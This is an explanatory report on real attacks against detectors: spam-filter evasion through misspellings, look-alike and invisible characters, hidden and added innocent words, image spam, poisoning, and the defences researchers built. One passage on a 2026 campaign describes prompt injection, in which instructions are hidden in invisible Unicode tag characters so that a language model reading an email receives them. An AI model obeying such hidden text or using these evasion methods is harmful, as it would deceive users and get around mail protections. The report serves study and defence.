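# Real attacks on spam filters, intrusion detectors, antivirus software and biometric checks

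## What are these detectors, and what counts as a real attack?

Spam filters, network intrusion detectors, antivirus scanners and biometric checks automatically sort what they receive into acceptable and unacceptable. A spam filter decides which emails reach the inbox. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of attack. An antivirus scanner searches a computer's files for harmful programs. A biometric check compares a person's finger, face or voice with one on record to verify the person's identity. In this report, *detector* means any of these four systems, whether people wrote its rules by hand or a program learned them from examples.

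A spammer trying to reach buyers, an intruder trying to get into a network and an impostor trying to get somebody else's money all gain when a detector makes a mistake. For that reason, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) treated spam filtering, intrusion detection and biometric authentication as one problem. In all three, an adversary can alter the input on purpose and adapt when the defender responds.

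An attacker has to change whatever the detector reads. A spam filter reads the words of an email and usually its headers, the lines at the top that record its sender and route. An intrusion detection system reads packets, the small blocks in which computers send data across a network. An antivirus scanner reads the contents of a file, or runs the program and watches what it does. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that adding code that never runs does nothing against a detector that goes by behaviour. A biometric check reads a sensor's measurement of part of the body.

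These readings are only indirect evidence of what the defender cares about, and attackers exploit cases where that evidence is misleading. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* that a message is spam because it was mailed blindly to thousands of people, and that any innocent text becomes spam if sent that way. Filtering by words works only because spammers tend to write about the same few things in the same style. Similarly, a fingerprint sensor measures a pattern of ridges, which usually means that the finger's owner is present.

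### Signatures and scores

The simplest detectors look for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as a string of bytes, whose presence marks a file or packet as a known attack. Early spam filters did the same with keywords. The filter in Microsoft Outlook 2000 had 58 patterns, one of which matched any message whose body contained ",000", "!!" and "$" together. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested all 58 on 1,099 messages that one of them had received, of which 481 were spam. After the researchers made the patterns ignore capitalization, they caught 53% of the spam, and about 95% of the messages they blocked were spam. Microsoft's original patterns, which treated "FREE" and "free" as different words, caught 39%.

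In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described spending six months writing such rules by hand. They worked well at first. Blocking every message containing the word "click" would have stopped 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, but also 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and each stricter rule blocked more legitimate mail.

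Graham then switched to a filter that learned from examples. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to calculate how strongly each word indicated spam. For each new message, it took the fifteen words with the most extreme values and combined them into a score, in this case the probability that the message was spam. Some of the best evidence came from strings a person would not have thought to look for, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page, which turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

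### A worked spam score

The rule for combining the words goes by the name of naive Bayes. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{message})}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds that a message is spam before anyone has looked at it. Each fraction after that is the likelihood ratio of one word $w_i$, which is how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter multiplies all these fractions. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently, which is false. Androutsopoulos and colleagues call that assumption overly simplistic but add that many studies have found the method surprisingly effective.

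Suppose a message contains two words that the filter has statistics for, "viagra" and "order". "Viagra" is 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "order" is 3 times as common, and half of all incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1. The odds that this message is spam are then 1 × 100 × 3 = 300. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, 300/301, or 0.997. Graham's filter blocked anything above 0.9, so it would block this message.

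A probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9, so the message's odds exceed the threshold by a factor of about 33. To get it delivered, a spammer has to reduce the odds by at least that much. The spammer can either remove a word with a large ratio or add words with ratios below 1, such as "though", "tonight" and "apparently", which were much rarer in spam than in the rest of Graham's mail.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) puts the same rule into logarithms, so that the words' contributions add up instead of multiplying. In that form the example message scores 4.6 + 1.1 = 5.7 against a threshold of 2.2. Each possible change to the message has a cost and lowers the score by some amount, and the attacker wants the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score below the threshold.

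### Where to put the threshold

A threshold is the score at which a detector's classification changes, and choosing one means deciding which mistakes to accept. For a naive Bayes filter, a threshold of $t$ is right for someone who thinks blocking a legitimate message is exactly $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as letting a spam message through. That ratio is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 999 at a threshold of 0.999.

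Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, measured what this costs, using 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spam messages. With the number of words tuned separately for each threshold, the same kind of filter gave these results:

| Blocking threshold | Spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam |
|---|---|---|
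| 0.5 | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 78.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 63.1% | 100% |

Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest saved about two legitimate emails from being blocked and let in more than ninety extra spam messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to blocked mail. If the filter deletes it unread, losing even two legitimate emails may be unacceptable. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam one. He also noted that the better a filter gets, the less often users check the mail it has blocked.

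Biometric scores run the other way, measuring how closely a sample resembles the one on record, so a higher threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate, or false rejection rate, is the share of comparisons between two samples from the same person that fall short of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests fingerprint software on both. NIST's *MINEX III Report Card* (2026) for one company's product includes a typical requirement that the software reject no more than 2% of comparisons between samples from the same finger when the threshold is set to pass at most 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people's fingers. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that a good balance might be one false match in 10,000 and one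 false rejection in 100,000.

Such figures do not measure security against a deliberate attack. The prints in NIST's test came from travellers at US ports of entry, and the "impostors" were pairs of different travellers. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore measures how often a stranger's own finger is accepted as yours, not how often a copy of your finger would be. Ordinary tests of other detectors have the same problem. They assume that future inputs will resemble the ones already collected, and Biggio and colleagues argue that an adversary breaks this assumption. Occasional retraining is not enough either because, as Dalvi and colleagues stress, the inputs change in response to the detector itself.

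### Evasion, poisoning and false alarms

Attackers can exploit a detector in three main ways.

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector accepts it. For example, a spammer might misspell "viagra" so that the filter no longer recognises the word. The attacker can change only so much, because the altered email still has to sell something and an altered virus still has to run. Dalvi and colleagues built this limit into their model, in which a spammer stops disguising a message before it is too garbled to bring in customers.

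Poisoning means feeding a detector false examples so that it learns the wrong rule. It works only on detectors that learn. Graham proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, with the filter learning from whichever the user pressed. If thousands of people share a filter of that sort, a spammer can open some accounts, send advertisements to them and mark every one as legitimate. (Graham wanted a separate filter for each user, which would confine the damage to the spammer's own mailbox.)

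In a false-alarm attack, an attacker makes harmless input look malicious, so that the detector blocks it or overwhelms its operators with alerts. For example, the attacker might send a company thousands of harmless packets, each containing the signature of a known attack, so that staff have to work out which alerts, if any, are real.

The research literature classifies attacks slightly differently, by the damage they do. Biggio and colleagues call it an integrity violation when a detector accepts something malicious, and an availability violation when legitimate users lose access to a service. Evasion violates integrity, and false-alarm attacks violate availability. Poisoning can do either, since a corrupted filter may let spam through or discard ordinary mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to the terminology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same distinction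 and also separates attacks by timing, with poisoning happening while a system is learning and evasion once it is in use.

### Four grades of evidence

Much of the published work on fooling detectors describes experiments, which are weak evidence of what criminals do. The cases below fall into four grades. "In the wild" means that real attackers used the attack for their own ends.

1. An attack seen in the wild, with known results. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face check of ID.me, an identity-verification company, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.
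2. An attempt seen in the wild, with unknown results. ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The count does not reveal how many other attempts succeeded.
3. A test of a deployed product by a researcher or journalist. Researchers got past the email protection sold by the security company Proofpoint after training a model of their own to imitate it. The weakness was real, but Vassilev and colleagues, who describe this case and both ID.me ones, class it as a demonstration that led to no attack in the wild.
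4. A laboratory result. Dalvi and colleagues played both sides, spammer and filter, and assumed that each knew everything about the other, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

The order reflects how much each case reveals about actual crime, not how clever or dangerous the technique is. A laboratory study may well be more careful than a report of a real attack. Records of real attacks are also biased, because a deception that works perfectly may leave nothing to count. Many of the known successes are therefore ones that were exposed later, sometimes in court.

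### Where the research began

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on learned detectors to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a filter while leaving the text readable. The subject became famous ten years later, when Christian Szegedy and others found that changes too small to see could make an image-recognition system mislabel a picture.

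These attacks have no clear starting date. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances of evasion to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and Tsutomu Matsumoto's group had tried fake fingerprints on biometric systems before 2004. Researchers devised the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against software that automatically wrote signatures for computer worms.

Graham writes in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the first papers on Bayesian spam filters seem to date from 1998. The more effective of the two filters they described caught 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues reported that spammers had already learned to fool filters of this type by adding innocent words and breaking up incriminating ones with stray punctuation.

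## How do misspelled words get past a spam filter?

The example message contained the words "viagra" and "order", and its odds of being spam were 300. Suppose the spammer writes "v1agra" instead. That string never appeared in either kind of mail the filter was trained on, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds. The odds are now 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, a probability of 0.75. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the message goes through. Changing one letter cut the odds by a factor of 100, when a factor of about 33 would have been enough.

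The advantage lasts until the filter learns the new spelling. Suppose it retrains on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages and adds one to every count, a standard precaution against dividing by zero. Once recipients have reported three copies, "v1agra" has a count of 4 in spam and 1 in legitimate mail. Its ratio is 4, so the message's odds of being spam are 12 and the probability is 0.92, and the filter blocks it. After 200 reports the ratio is 201, twice that of the correct spelling, because "Viagra" sometimes appears in legitimate mail, such as a joke or a note from a doctor, and "v1agra" rarely does.

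Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe the same cycle with "cheap" and "che4p". The cycle can repeat as soon as the spammer thinks of another spelling. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, call the delay between a new spelling and the updated filter the "spam counter lag", and each new spelling gives the spammer another lag. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, doubted that any ordinary learning filter could see enough variants in a reasonable time to keep up.

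On a joke web page, Rob Cockerham put the number of ways to spell "Viagra" at about 600 billion billion. Swapping letters for similar characters gives only 62,424 of them. The rest come from inserting stray characters between the letters, and most of those are illegible. In American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), the columnist Brian Hayes guessed that at least a million were readable.

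Hayes then checked how many different spellings spammers used. He read about 10,000 spam messages, found 113 spellings, and searched for each one in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. If spammers had been generating a new spelling for every message, most would have appeared only once. A few did, such as "VtAGGReA", all within a few days in June 2006. But "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times, and a typical spelling appeared repeatedly for a few months, then stopped for a while. Repeated spellings are easy for a learning filter to catch, and Hayes's own filter sent nearly all of these messages to the junk folder. The most common spellings were the correct ones. It puzzled Hayes that spammers disguised the words in some messages but sent thousands of others with no disguise.

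### What a program reads and what a person sees

Misspelling is one of several ways spammers disguise their messages. John Graham-Cumming compiled an early list of these disguises. He had written POPFile, a free program that sorted mail with naive Bayes, and read a great deal of spam to improve the program. The examples below come from his talk *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) and from Lee and Ng's collection of real spam.

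| Disguise | Example | What a simple filter extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | vjaggra | A word it has no statistics for |
| Look-alike characters | M0RTG4GE, Fántástìç | A word it has no statistics for |
| Spaces or punctuation inside a word | M O R T G A G E, mort gage | Single letters or fragments |
| Invisible material inside a word | "millionaire" with a hidden comment in the middle | Two fragments, "milli" and "onaire" |

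Spacing and invisible material attack an earlier step than misspelling does. Before a filter can look up any statistics, it has to cut the message into words, and it usually cuts at spaces and punctuation. If the cuts fall in the wrong places, the filter never looks up "mortgage" at all. (A filter can still learn that "mort" and "gage" are bad signs, as Lee and Ng point out, but the spammer can then put the space somewhere else.)

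All of these disguises work because the text a program processes differs from what a person perceives. People recognise a word from its rough shape and the words around it, so they barely notice a 1 in place of an i. Other differences come from the way computers display mail. Many emails are written in HTML, the code of web pages, and the recipient's mail program turns that code into text on a screen but leaves some of it out. For instance, it skips notes called comments, so a word with a comment in the middle looks whole on the screen but is broken in the code. Spammers could also hide whole paragraphs of harmless text in code that isn't displayed.

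In a trick that Graham-Cumming named "Slice and Dice", the spammer cut the message into vertical strips a few letters wide and put each strip into its own column of a table. On the screen, the columns lined up to form ordinary sentences. A filter reading the code from top to bottom got one strip after another and found no words.

The remedy was to make the filter analyze something closer to the text a person sees. By January 2003, POPFile removed comments and rejoined spaced-out letters before it calculated anything. Graham-Cumming expected filters to eventually need a rendering engine, the part of a browser that works out what a page looks like.

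### How common were the disguises?

Graham-Cumming turned his talk into a public catalogue, the Spammers' Compendium, and added a trick only when he or a volunteer had found it in real spam. The catalogue had 55 entries by the time Graham-Cumming (2006) proposed, in *SPUTR*, a systematic way to name the tricks by purpose. The purposes included disguising incriminating words, adding innocent ones, preventing a filter from dividing the text into words, and hiding web addresses from blacklists. The magazine Virus Bulletin has hosted the catalogue since 2008 on its page *The Spammers' Compendium*.

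Spammers could use these tricks without inventing or understanding them, because commercial software applied them automatically. Graham-Cumming examined one such bulk-mail program, Send-Safe, for Virus Bulletin (2005). Users listed the words they wanted to hide, and the program split those words with invisible material. It included a copy of SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, so that customers could test a message before sending it. Prices ran from $50 for 400,000 messages to $3,000 for 300 million, which is a thousandth of a cent per message. Graham-Cumming thought the program would fool older filters that searched for keywords, but that an up-to-date filter could easily remove the inserted material.

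In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected in decoy mailboxes between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some kind of trick to get past filters, counting methods such as hidden innocent words and disguised web addresses. Simple tricks with the text itself, such as spacing out a word or putting accents and asterisks in it, appeared in 20%.

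A Microsoft study from the same period gives a similar figure for disguised words. Volunteers who used Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, sorted random samples of their own mail, and Microsoft researcher Geoff Hulten presented the results at a conference. According to an attendee's notes on an Apache Software Foundation website (2004), the share of spam with obscured words had risen to 20% by 2004, and the average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73 in about a year.

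But Graham-Cumming also found that the share of spam with no tricks was growing. Both trends can be true if some spammers gave up tricks while the rest used more. He believed that some spammers had realised that disguises made their mail easier to spot, and he predicted that the shrewder ones would use fewer of them in 2005. Once a filter has been retrained, "v1agra" is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because legitimate senders don't write it that way.

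Neither study measured delivery. A decoy mailbox accepts everything, so its contents reveal what spammers sent and not what reached anyone's inbox.

### Which tricks died out, and which persisted?

If filters drive spammers from one trick to the next, each trick should fade once filters can detect it. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tested this on 2.2 million spam messages that one archive had collected between 1998 and 2010. They ran every message through six versions of SpamAssassin released from 2002 to 2009. SpamAssassin applies hundreds of hand-written rules, each of which adds points to a message's score, and normally treats a message as spam when the total passes 5. The researchers turned off the rules that checked outside blacklists because they could not reconstruct what those lists had contained years earlier.

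Most releases did best against spam from the year before they came out. The January 2007 release outperformed every other release on more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but on under 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues concluded that programmers write rules for the spam they have already seen, and that spammers start to drop the habits those rules target as soon as the rules appear.

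Subject lines in capital letters fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them, but illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% and became rarer only after 2008. Half of the ten most persistent features concerned how the sending computer identified itself to the receiving one, not the wording of the message. Spammers who sent mail through other people's infected computers may have had little control over that.

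An earlier study by Pu and Webb found that spammers began to abandon words broken up with HTML at the end of 2003, and attributed this to better filters. Guerra and colleagues supported that explanation by pointing out that SpamAssassin first included rules against the trick in 2004. But by those dates, the decline began before the rules came out, so the rules can't have started it. Graham-Cumming's figures also show hidden comments becoming rarer before May 2004. Other filters may have been responsible, since POPFile was already removing comments in early 2003.

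Another difficulty is that these studies count matches to rules, and a rule can stop matching while spammers still use the trick it was written to catch. One SpamAssassin rule looked for four particular misspellings of "Viagra", so it would have looked extinct if spammers had switched to a fifth. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, suggest that all such tests eventually die out in this way. They examined 169,274 messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007 and classed 51% of SpamAssassin's tests as extinct, against 48% in Pu and Webb's study. The results for persistent tests differed much more, with 31% in Irwin and Friedman's study and 13% in Pu and Webb's. The comparison is rough because Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own.

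Guerra and colleagues' data also suggest an answer to Hayes's puzzle about the undisguised messages. They found old and new styles of spam side by side every year. Even in 2010, about a fifth of spam was of a "classical" type that all six releases detected fairly well, probably including messages that simply said "Viagra". Spammers had different skills and software, and some were years behind others. A filter that discards old rules to make room for new ones may therefore let old spam back in.

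### Image spam

Some spammers stopped disguising words and put their message in pictures instead. Graham-Cumming's 2003 talk included an email that consisted only of pictures loaded from a website. The method became popular in 2006, when spammers turned the whole advertisement into a picture and attached it to an email with little or no text for a filter to score. The security company Kaspersky called graphics the distinguishing feature of that year's spam.

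Defenders responded with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns letters in a picture into text, so that an ordinary spam filter could score it. They also made signatures of known spam pictures so that a filter could block further copies without extracting their text.

Biggio and colleagues report that spammers responded by adding random specks and distortions to each picture. People could still read the advertisement, but the noise confused the OCR software. It also made each copy different, so signatures no longer matched. Ross Thomas and Dmitry Samosseiko of Sophos confirmed in *The game goes on* (2006) that randomised pictures sometimes got past filters that examined content.

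Researchers then stopped trying to read the text in the pictures and trained detectors on general visual features instead, because an advertisement full of lettering doesn't look much like a holiday photograph. These detectors told the two apart accurately. Spammers' next move would have been to make their pictures look more like photographs, with more colours and objects.

Image spam declined before spammers began imitating photographs. Biggio and colleagues call the reason debatable. The new detectors may have contributed, but pictures also took longer to produce than text and used more bandwidth, which limited how many messages a spammer could send. Imitating photographs would have made the files even larger. Because spammers earn very little per message, sending fewer messages could make even a successful evasion unprofitable.

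It is not clear how large the wave was. Biggio and colleagues describe massive volumes in 2006 and 2007. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) counted attachments in 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and found pictures in fewer than 5% of them in every year. Their messages came from the archive that Guerra and colleagues also used, which Bruce Guenter built from his own decoy addresses. In 2006 one of those addresses received a flood of largely duplicate spam, so the archive may be a poor guide to that year.

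### Filters that recognise a disguised word

A filter that could work out the intended word would not have to learn each misspelling separately. In 2005, Lee and Ng built a program to do this. It treats a disguised word as a dictionary word that someone mistyped on purpose. At each letter, the typist may type the right character, a similar one or a meaningless extra one, or may skip the letter. The program learned how likely each of these is from 160 lines of real spam that the researchers had corrected by hand. Given a string such as "m0rt*g*age", it searches for the sequence of dictionary words most likely to have produced it. Because it uses the appearance and sound of characters, it can handle substitutions that were not in its training data, such as "<" for "c".

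On 606 further lines of spam, the program recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It also recovered 59 of 60 variants of "viagra", but turned the last, "viaverga", into "via verge". It was slow, processing 240 characters a second, so a 2,000-character email would have taken more than eight seconds. It also misread about 5% of undisguised words. Lee and Ng did not test whether the program helped a spam filter catch more spam.

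Modern spam filters are often neural networks, which work on numbers, so an encoder first has to turn each word into a list of numbers. Older encoders looked words up in a table, and a misspelled word was either missing from the table or broke into unfamiliar pieces. Google's engineers introduced RETVec, an encoder that uses no table (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A small neural network converts up to 16 of a word's characters into 256 numbers, which act as the word's position on a kind of map.

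Training determines where words land on that map. The researchers took 88.8 million distinct words and strings from 157 languages, added random strings, and made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with up to four typing errors. They then trained the network to place versions of the same word close together and different words far apart, so "v1agra" should land near "viagra" even if no spammer has used it before. A filter built on this encoder would treat the two spellings much alike from the first message. In the worked example, the new spelling would start with a ratio nearer 100 than 1, so the spammer could no longer rely on it to get messages through until the filter was retrained.

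Bursztein and colleagues tested the RETVec text encoder on news articles, product reviews and spoken-style commands. With errors in 20% of the words, it was up to 15% more resilient than rival encoders. Google replaced the previous encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec, and reported that the spam detection rate improved by 38% over the baseline, the false-positive rate fell by 19.4%, and the model used 83% less of Google's specialised computing hardware.

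Those are large gains for a filter already in service, but Google did not give the baseline. The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so a 38% improvement means the old classifier caught less than about 73% of whatever Google was counting. The figure probably describes one component or a difficult subset of spam, rather than Gmail's filtering as a whole. Google also did not separate the benefit of recognising disguised words from the benefits of the other changes to the model.

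### Invisible characters in 2026

The old trick of splitting a word with something invisible returned on a large scale in February 2026. Microsoft researchers came across it while looking for prompt injection, which is text planted in an email to instruct a language model that will read it. Attackers can hide such instructions by writing them in "tag" characters. These belong to Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, and they mirror the ordinary alphabet. Most programs display nothing for them, so a language model may receive a sentence where a person sees a blank.

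Microsoft wrote a signature to detect any email containing tag characters. The first version kept raising false alarms because the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales contain these characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches were harmless, including test messages from security researchers.

On 8 February the signature matched about 21,000 messages, and on 9 February more than 1.3 million. The messages offered business loans and lines of credit, came from domains with names such as "digitalcapitalboost", and, in the sample Microsoft examined, contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so a program received "fun" and "ding" with that character between them, while the recipient saw the normal word. A filter searching for "funding" would miss it. Microsoft thinks the more valuable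 target was the learned filters, which often split text into familiar pieces before classifying it.

At first, the senders sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday, peaking on 26 February, and almost none on weekends. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. The high-volume phase ended after 15 May, though small numbers of messages continued into June. The senders used the marketing service ActiveCampaign, whose good reputation may have helped the messages look legitimate.

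These are counts of attempts. Microsoft reports that its email protection flagged over 99% of the messages by methods that did not depend on the invisible characters, such as checking the reputation of the sender and links. That is strong evidence that the trick did little against Microsoft's own filters as a whole. Microsoft does not reveal how many messages reached an inbox or how many recipients replied, so the delivery rate is unknown. If those methods also missed just under 1% of the messages on the busiest day, they missed as many as 23,000 that day, though the tag-character signature may have stopped some of them. How the campaign fared against other companies' filters is unknown.

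The defences are the same as in 2003, but with more computing power. A filter can strip out invisible characters before it reads the text, or it can work from the message's appearance, as Graham-Cumming foresaw. Microsoft's system can take a picture of an email and run OCR on it. Invisible characters are also so rare in honest mail that their presence is a good sign of abuse, just as "v1agra" became one. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own checks treat heavy use of these characters as suspicious, and that the characters otherwise don't affect the result. The loan campaign ran for months before its senders started using invisible characters, and it continued after they stopped.

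## How does added harmless text fool a filter?

A spammer can also spell "viagra" correctly and add good words, which are words common in legitimate mail. The example message had odds of 300 of being spam, and the filter blocked anything above 9. Suppose the spammer adds a word that is 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1/20. The odds fall to 300 × 1/20 = 15, a probability of 0.94, and the filter still blocks the message. A second such word lowers the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43, and the message gets through with the advertisement intact.

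In logarithms, the message's score starts at 5.7 and each good word subtracts 3.0, so two of them lower it to −0.3, well below the threshold of 2.2. The filter adds up the evidence from every word regardless of where it appears, so innocent words in one paragraph cancel incriminating words in another. A person would still recognize an advertisement for Viagra with a note about a meeting underneath. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, traced the weakness to the "naive" part of naive Bayes, which makes such filters accept a good word anywhere in the message.

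A spammer can misspell only so many words before customers can't understand the sales pitch, but can add any amount of other text without changing the pitch.

### Finding words that work

It is hard for spammers to know which words a filter associates with legitimate mail. Early spammers guessed, adding random dictionary words or passages from books and news articles. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that neither worked well and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Most of the random words had never appeared in his mail, so the filter treated them as roughly neutral. Randomly generated sender names, such as Krystal and Louella, made the spam easier to catch because none of the strangers who sent him legitimate mail had those names.

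The best words for a spammer to add would be the names of the recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work. Graham argued in 2002 that these words differ from person to person and that spammers cannot find them out. In 2004 Graham-Cumming used his own filter, POPFile, to test whether a spammer could. He described the experiment in a Virus Bulletin article, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006).

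Graham-Cumming first added random words to copies of a short spam message and sent them without learning which got through. Only 0.04% did. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a link to a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived. A second Bayesian program used the results to learn which words tended to appear in the messages that got through. This gave him a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

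Ten thousand messages is far too many for one inbox, and Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical. But he also tried a simpler method that needed no feedback. He collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address on public web pages, and his filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail. This was less effective than sending the 10,000 messages, but it showed that spammers could find out more than Graham had thought.

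### Why mail programs block remote images

Graham-Cumming's feedback depended on how mail programs display pictures. An email can contain a picture's web address instead of the picture itself, and the recipient's program then fetches the picture from the sender's computer. The picture can be too small to see. If each test message uses a different address, the sender can tell from each request which message someone has opened.

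Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, connected the experiment to a change in Microsoft's mail program, Outlook Express. With Windows XP Service Pack 2, the program stopped fetching pictures in messages from people outside the user's address book. Microsoft's stated purpose was to stop spammers from confirming which addresses were active, but the change also cut off the feedback that Graham-Cumming's attack needed. Without that feedback, a sender can't tell whether the filter blocked a message or the recipient ignored it.

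Graham-Cumming pointed out that even when images are blocked, a spammer can get feedback from delivery-failure notices and error codes sent by the receiving computer. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, mentioned that a spammer could more directly have an account behind the filter and see what arrives. That does not help against one person's private filter, but it could help a lot against a large mail service where anyone can open an account and all users share a filter.

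### How many words does it take?

Wittel and Wu, at the University of California, Davis, also measured how well guessing works. In 2004 they made thousands of versions of one short advertisement for a spyware remover, each with 10 to 400 added words. Some versions used words from a dictionary and others used common English words. The researchers ran the messages through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

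With 100 common words added, SpamBayes accepted 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate and rated the other 57 "unsure". With 100 dictionary words it accepted none, and with 400 it accepted 858. With 50 common words it accepted none and rated 984 unsure, although Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 were enough to get spam past SpamBayes.

CRM114 blocked every version, and adding common words moved its scores further towards spam. Unlike a simple naive Bayes filter, it uses sequences of words. Wittel and Wu suggested that the added text happened to contain sequences the filter had already learned to associate with spam. The test used only one advertisement, and critics objected that its emails had very little header information, which most real filters rely on heavily.

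In 2005, Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft ran a much larger test. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had sorted by hand. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, but chooses all the weights together to fit the users' labels as well as possible. The researchers then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

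| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback, from the best list | 112 words | 149 words |
| With feedback, taking the first good words found | 59 words, after 3,083 test messages | 20 words, after 4,262 test messages |
| With feedback, searching for the best words | 29 words, after 61,982 test messages | 9 words, after 68,987 test messages |

The lists in the first row contained words that were common in ordinary English but rare in a public collection of spam. The best list against naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, and the best against maximum entropy came from internet discussion groups. Each was the worst list against the other filter, where the numbers rose to 257 and 735 words. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use, so the figures in the first row make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be.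 Adding the most frequent English words instead took at least 845 of them. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them.

An attacker who gets feedback from the filter can find good words by starting with a message that the filter only just blocks, then adding one word at a time to see which words make the filter accept it. Whether it is worth sending tens of thousands of test messages depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

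The example message needed only two good words because it contained little evidence of any kind. A typical blocked message in the Hotmail data was much further above the threshold, relative to the strength of the available words. The best single word covered 13% of the distance to the threshold against the naive Bayes filter and 63% against the maximum entropy filter. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary use, but it depended more on a few very strong words, so an attacker who could discover them needed fewer.

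Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their simulated attack added up to 100 words from the best lists to each message. The amount of spam blocked fell by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on examples of the attack, both blocked about as much spam as they had originally. This protection lasts only if defenders retrain faster than spammers can find new words, and Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped that defenders would.

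Retraining works differently on good words than on "v1agra". Suppose a good word appears in 2% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam, a spam-to-legitimate ratio of 1/20. Once spammers put it in 2% of all spam, the ratio is 1, and the word no longer helps them against a retrained filter. But legitimate senders keep using the word, so it doesn't become strong evidence of spam unless spammers use it far more than they do.

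### Hidden text in real email

A hundred unrelated words under an advertisement look strange to the recipient, so spammers hide them. Graham-Cumming included this method in his 2003 list of tricks as "Invisible Ink". The sender chooses a size, colour or position that makes the words invisible on the screen but leaves them in the code that the filter reads.

Cisco's security research group, Talos, monitored the practice from March 2024 to July 2025 and found it widespread in malicious email. A scam message that impersonated PayPal contained a hidden sentence confirming an order. A phishing email, which tries to trick the recipient into giving up a password or other valuable information, impersonated a health insurer and contained an invisible line about soup recipes. Another email displayed English text but contained hidden French words, which caused Microsoft's filter to misidentify the message's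 language. A filter that relies on language identification may then apply the wrong standard to the message.

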